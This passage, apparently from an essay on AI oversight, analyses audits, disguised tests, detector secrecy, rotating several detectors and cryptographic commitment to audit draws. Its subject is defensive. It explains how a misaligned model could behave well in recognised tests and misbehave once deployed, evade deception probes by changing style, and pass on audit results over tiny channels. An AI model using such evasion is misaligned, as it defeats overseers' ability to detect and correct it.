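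*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident, attributes the danger to agents that, all at once, expected an audit, could reach the record it would examine and doubted that it would catch them. In the model, either putting the record out of reach or making detection sufficiently certain is enough to make the audit safe. The paper also warns that deterrence fades if agents repeatedly see others break the rules without consequences. An overseer who keeps the draw secret should therefore let agents see that some audits lead to penalties.

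### Hiding whether a task is real

Before deployment, an overseer may want to hide from a model whether it is being tested, because a misaligned model that can recognise tests can behave well in all of them and misbehave afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who prevents this by resetting the model's memory after each task or running identical copies in parallel. The model then can't remember how many tasks it has already done, which game theorists call imperfect recall. Each test in the study also looks exactly like the real task.

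A misaligned model in this game gains R if it takes the bad action in deployment and loses 1 if it takes the good action there. It gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it, and its actions in a test have no direct payoff. Since it can't tell the tasks apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability g in all of them.

Suppose the developer runs N tests and deploys only models that take the good action every time. The misaligned model's average payoff is then

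g^N × [(1 − g) × R − g]

where g^N is its chance of passing and the rest is its payoff once deployed. Maximising this gives

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

| Tests | Good behaviour per task, R = 1 | Passes every test, R = 1 | Good behaviour per task, R = 9 | Passes every test, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | almost 0% | 88% | 0.2% |

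The tests screen out misaligned models, because a model that behaved well enough to pass reliably would have almost no chance to do what it wants once deployed. They also restrain the misaligned models that pass, because those models behave as well in deployment as they did in the tests. With ten tests and R = 9, only 13% of misaligned models pass, and those take the good action 82% of the time.

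Whether the developer should deploy a disciplined misaligned model depends on the stakes. In the earlier deployment example, a good outcome was worth 1 and a bad one −19, so the model would have to take the good action at least 95% of the time to be worth deploying. A misaligned model would accept that only if R were at least 19. If R is smaller, the best the developer can do is screen out misaligned models.

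The coding assistant described by Kovařík and colleagues is an extreme case, because it loses nothing by writing good code. It has a 37% chance of passing the tests, so they are a poor way to screen it out, but they do deter it from writing insecure code more than about once per thousand tasks. At that rate, an assistant that did a million real tasks would still write insecure code about a thousand times. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the deployed model a single task.

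#### Commitment and clues

The developer can screen out misaligned models without committing to a rule, but she needs commitment to get the most discipline. Chen and colleagues also consider a model that remembers its past tasks but doesn't know how many tests there will be. A random number of tests can then work as well as imperfect recall, but only if the developer can commit to it. The model will think its first task might be real only if she sometimes deploys it without any tests, and when the random number is zero, she would rather break the rule and test the model anyway.

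Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who can commit to a policy can still screen models almost perfectly by running enough tests, even if a model gets signals that partly reveal whether it is being tested. But the tests are worthless if the model can recognise them with certainty.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) notes that models may understand whether they are being evaluated or deployed, and that repeated selection can produce the same strategic behaviour in a model without this understanding. Hiding whether a task is real is probably harder than hiding an audit draw, because the overseer can generate the draw after the model has acted, while a convincing test has to get many details right. Convincing tests are even harder to build for long-running agents, because users want these agents to remember earlier work. An audit of a completed real task doesn't have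 to imitate anything, but it may come after the harm.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a detector's design secret stops adversaries from studying it, but it also stops critics from finding its flaws. Kumar's probes separated honest answers from deceptive ones almost perfectly until the model changed its writing style. If outsiders were told only that a secret detector was 99% accurate, they couldn't know whether its developer had tested it against such changes. The developer might not know whether the detector had this weakness either, and would have little incentive to disclose it.

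Different companies' detectors can share weaknesses, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments did, and secrecy can also hide this. If every developer kept its detector secret, a regulator might treat four detectors as independent safeguards without knowing that they all missed the same cases.

Even if the detector's design never leaks, secrecy protects it less with use, because developers change their models in response to its verdicts. Limiting the amount of information that escapes may not be enough to protect a secret either. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that agents which coordinate can use even a tiny channel to pass on the few facts that do the most damage. The paper is about leaks of confidential data, but the result of an audit draw is an extreme example of such a fact, because the agent needs only a yes or a no.

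Publishing a detector's design creates a risk that Kerckhoffs didn't have to consider. The description can end up in the training data of the next model the detector is meant to inspect, or an agent can look it up during a task. Developers who publish a design should therefore test the detector on models that have read the description. If it works only on models that haven't, it can be relied on only until the design leaks.

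### Rotation, several detectors and trusted auditors

An overseer who can't rely on one secret detector could build several and either draw one at random for each episode or run them all every time. Suppose she has three detectors whose errors are unrelated. Each catches 90% of bad cases, or 5% if the model has learned to evade it, and wrongly flags 5% of good cases.

| Detectors the model evades | Bad cases caught, one drawn at random | Bad cases caught, all three |
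|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.9% |
| One | 62% | 99% |
| Two | 33% | 91% |
| All three | 5% | 14% |

Running all three detectors catches far more bad cases, but it also raises the share of good cases flagged from 5% to 14%. It also reveals more about each detector if the results influence training. Rotating the detectors suits an overseer who can't review many false alarms or wants to save money. She could also keep one detector entirely in reserve.

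The figures for all three come from multiplying the miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are independent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses the same formula and describes independence as a substitute for a perfect measure that is easier to achieve. Independence may be hard to achieve for detectors, because those built in similar ways may miss the same cases. Pairing a probe with a check of the agent's actions is more promising, because a model would have to mislead both.

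Showing the detector to a few trusted auditors is a better way to deal with hidden errors. They can test it on cases the developer hasn't seen, compare it with other companies' detectors and publish its error rates without publishing its parameters. They need a lot of access to do this well. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, only the teams that could see the training data found the planted objective. But each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks, and an auditor paid by the developer may hesitate to report that a detector doesn't work.

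The overseer can keep the audit draws secret during the episodes and still let others verify them afterward. Before the episodes begin, she generates the draws and publishes a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the draws but would no longer match if she changed them. When the episodes are over, she publishes the draws, and anyone can check that they match the hash and that she audited the episodes they selected. Zhu and colleagues used a hash in this way to fix the schedule for their live experiment. Because the draws exist while the agents are working, the overseer has to store them where no agent can reach them.
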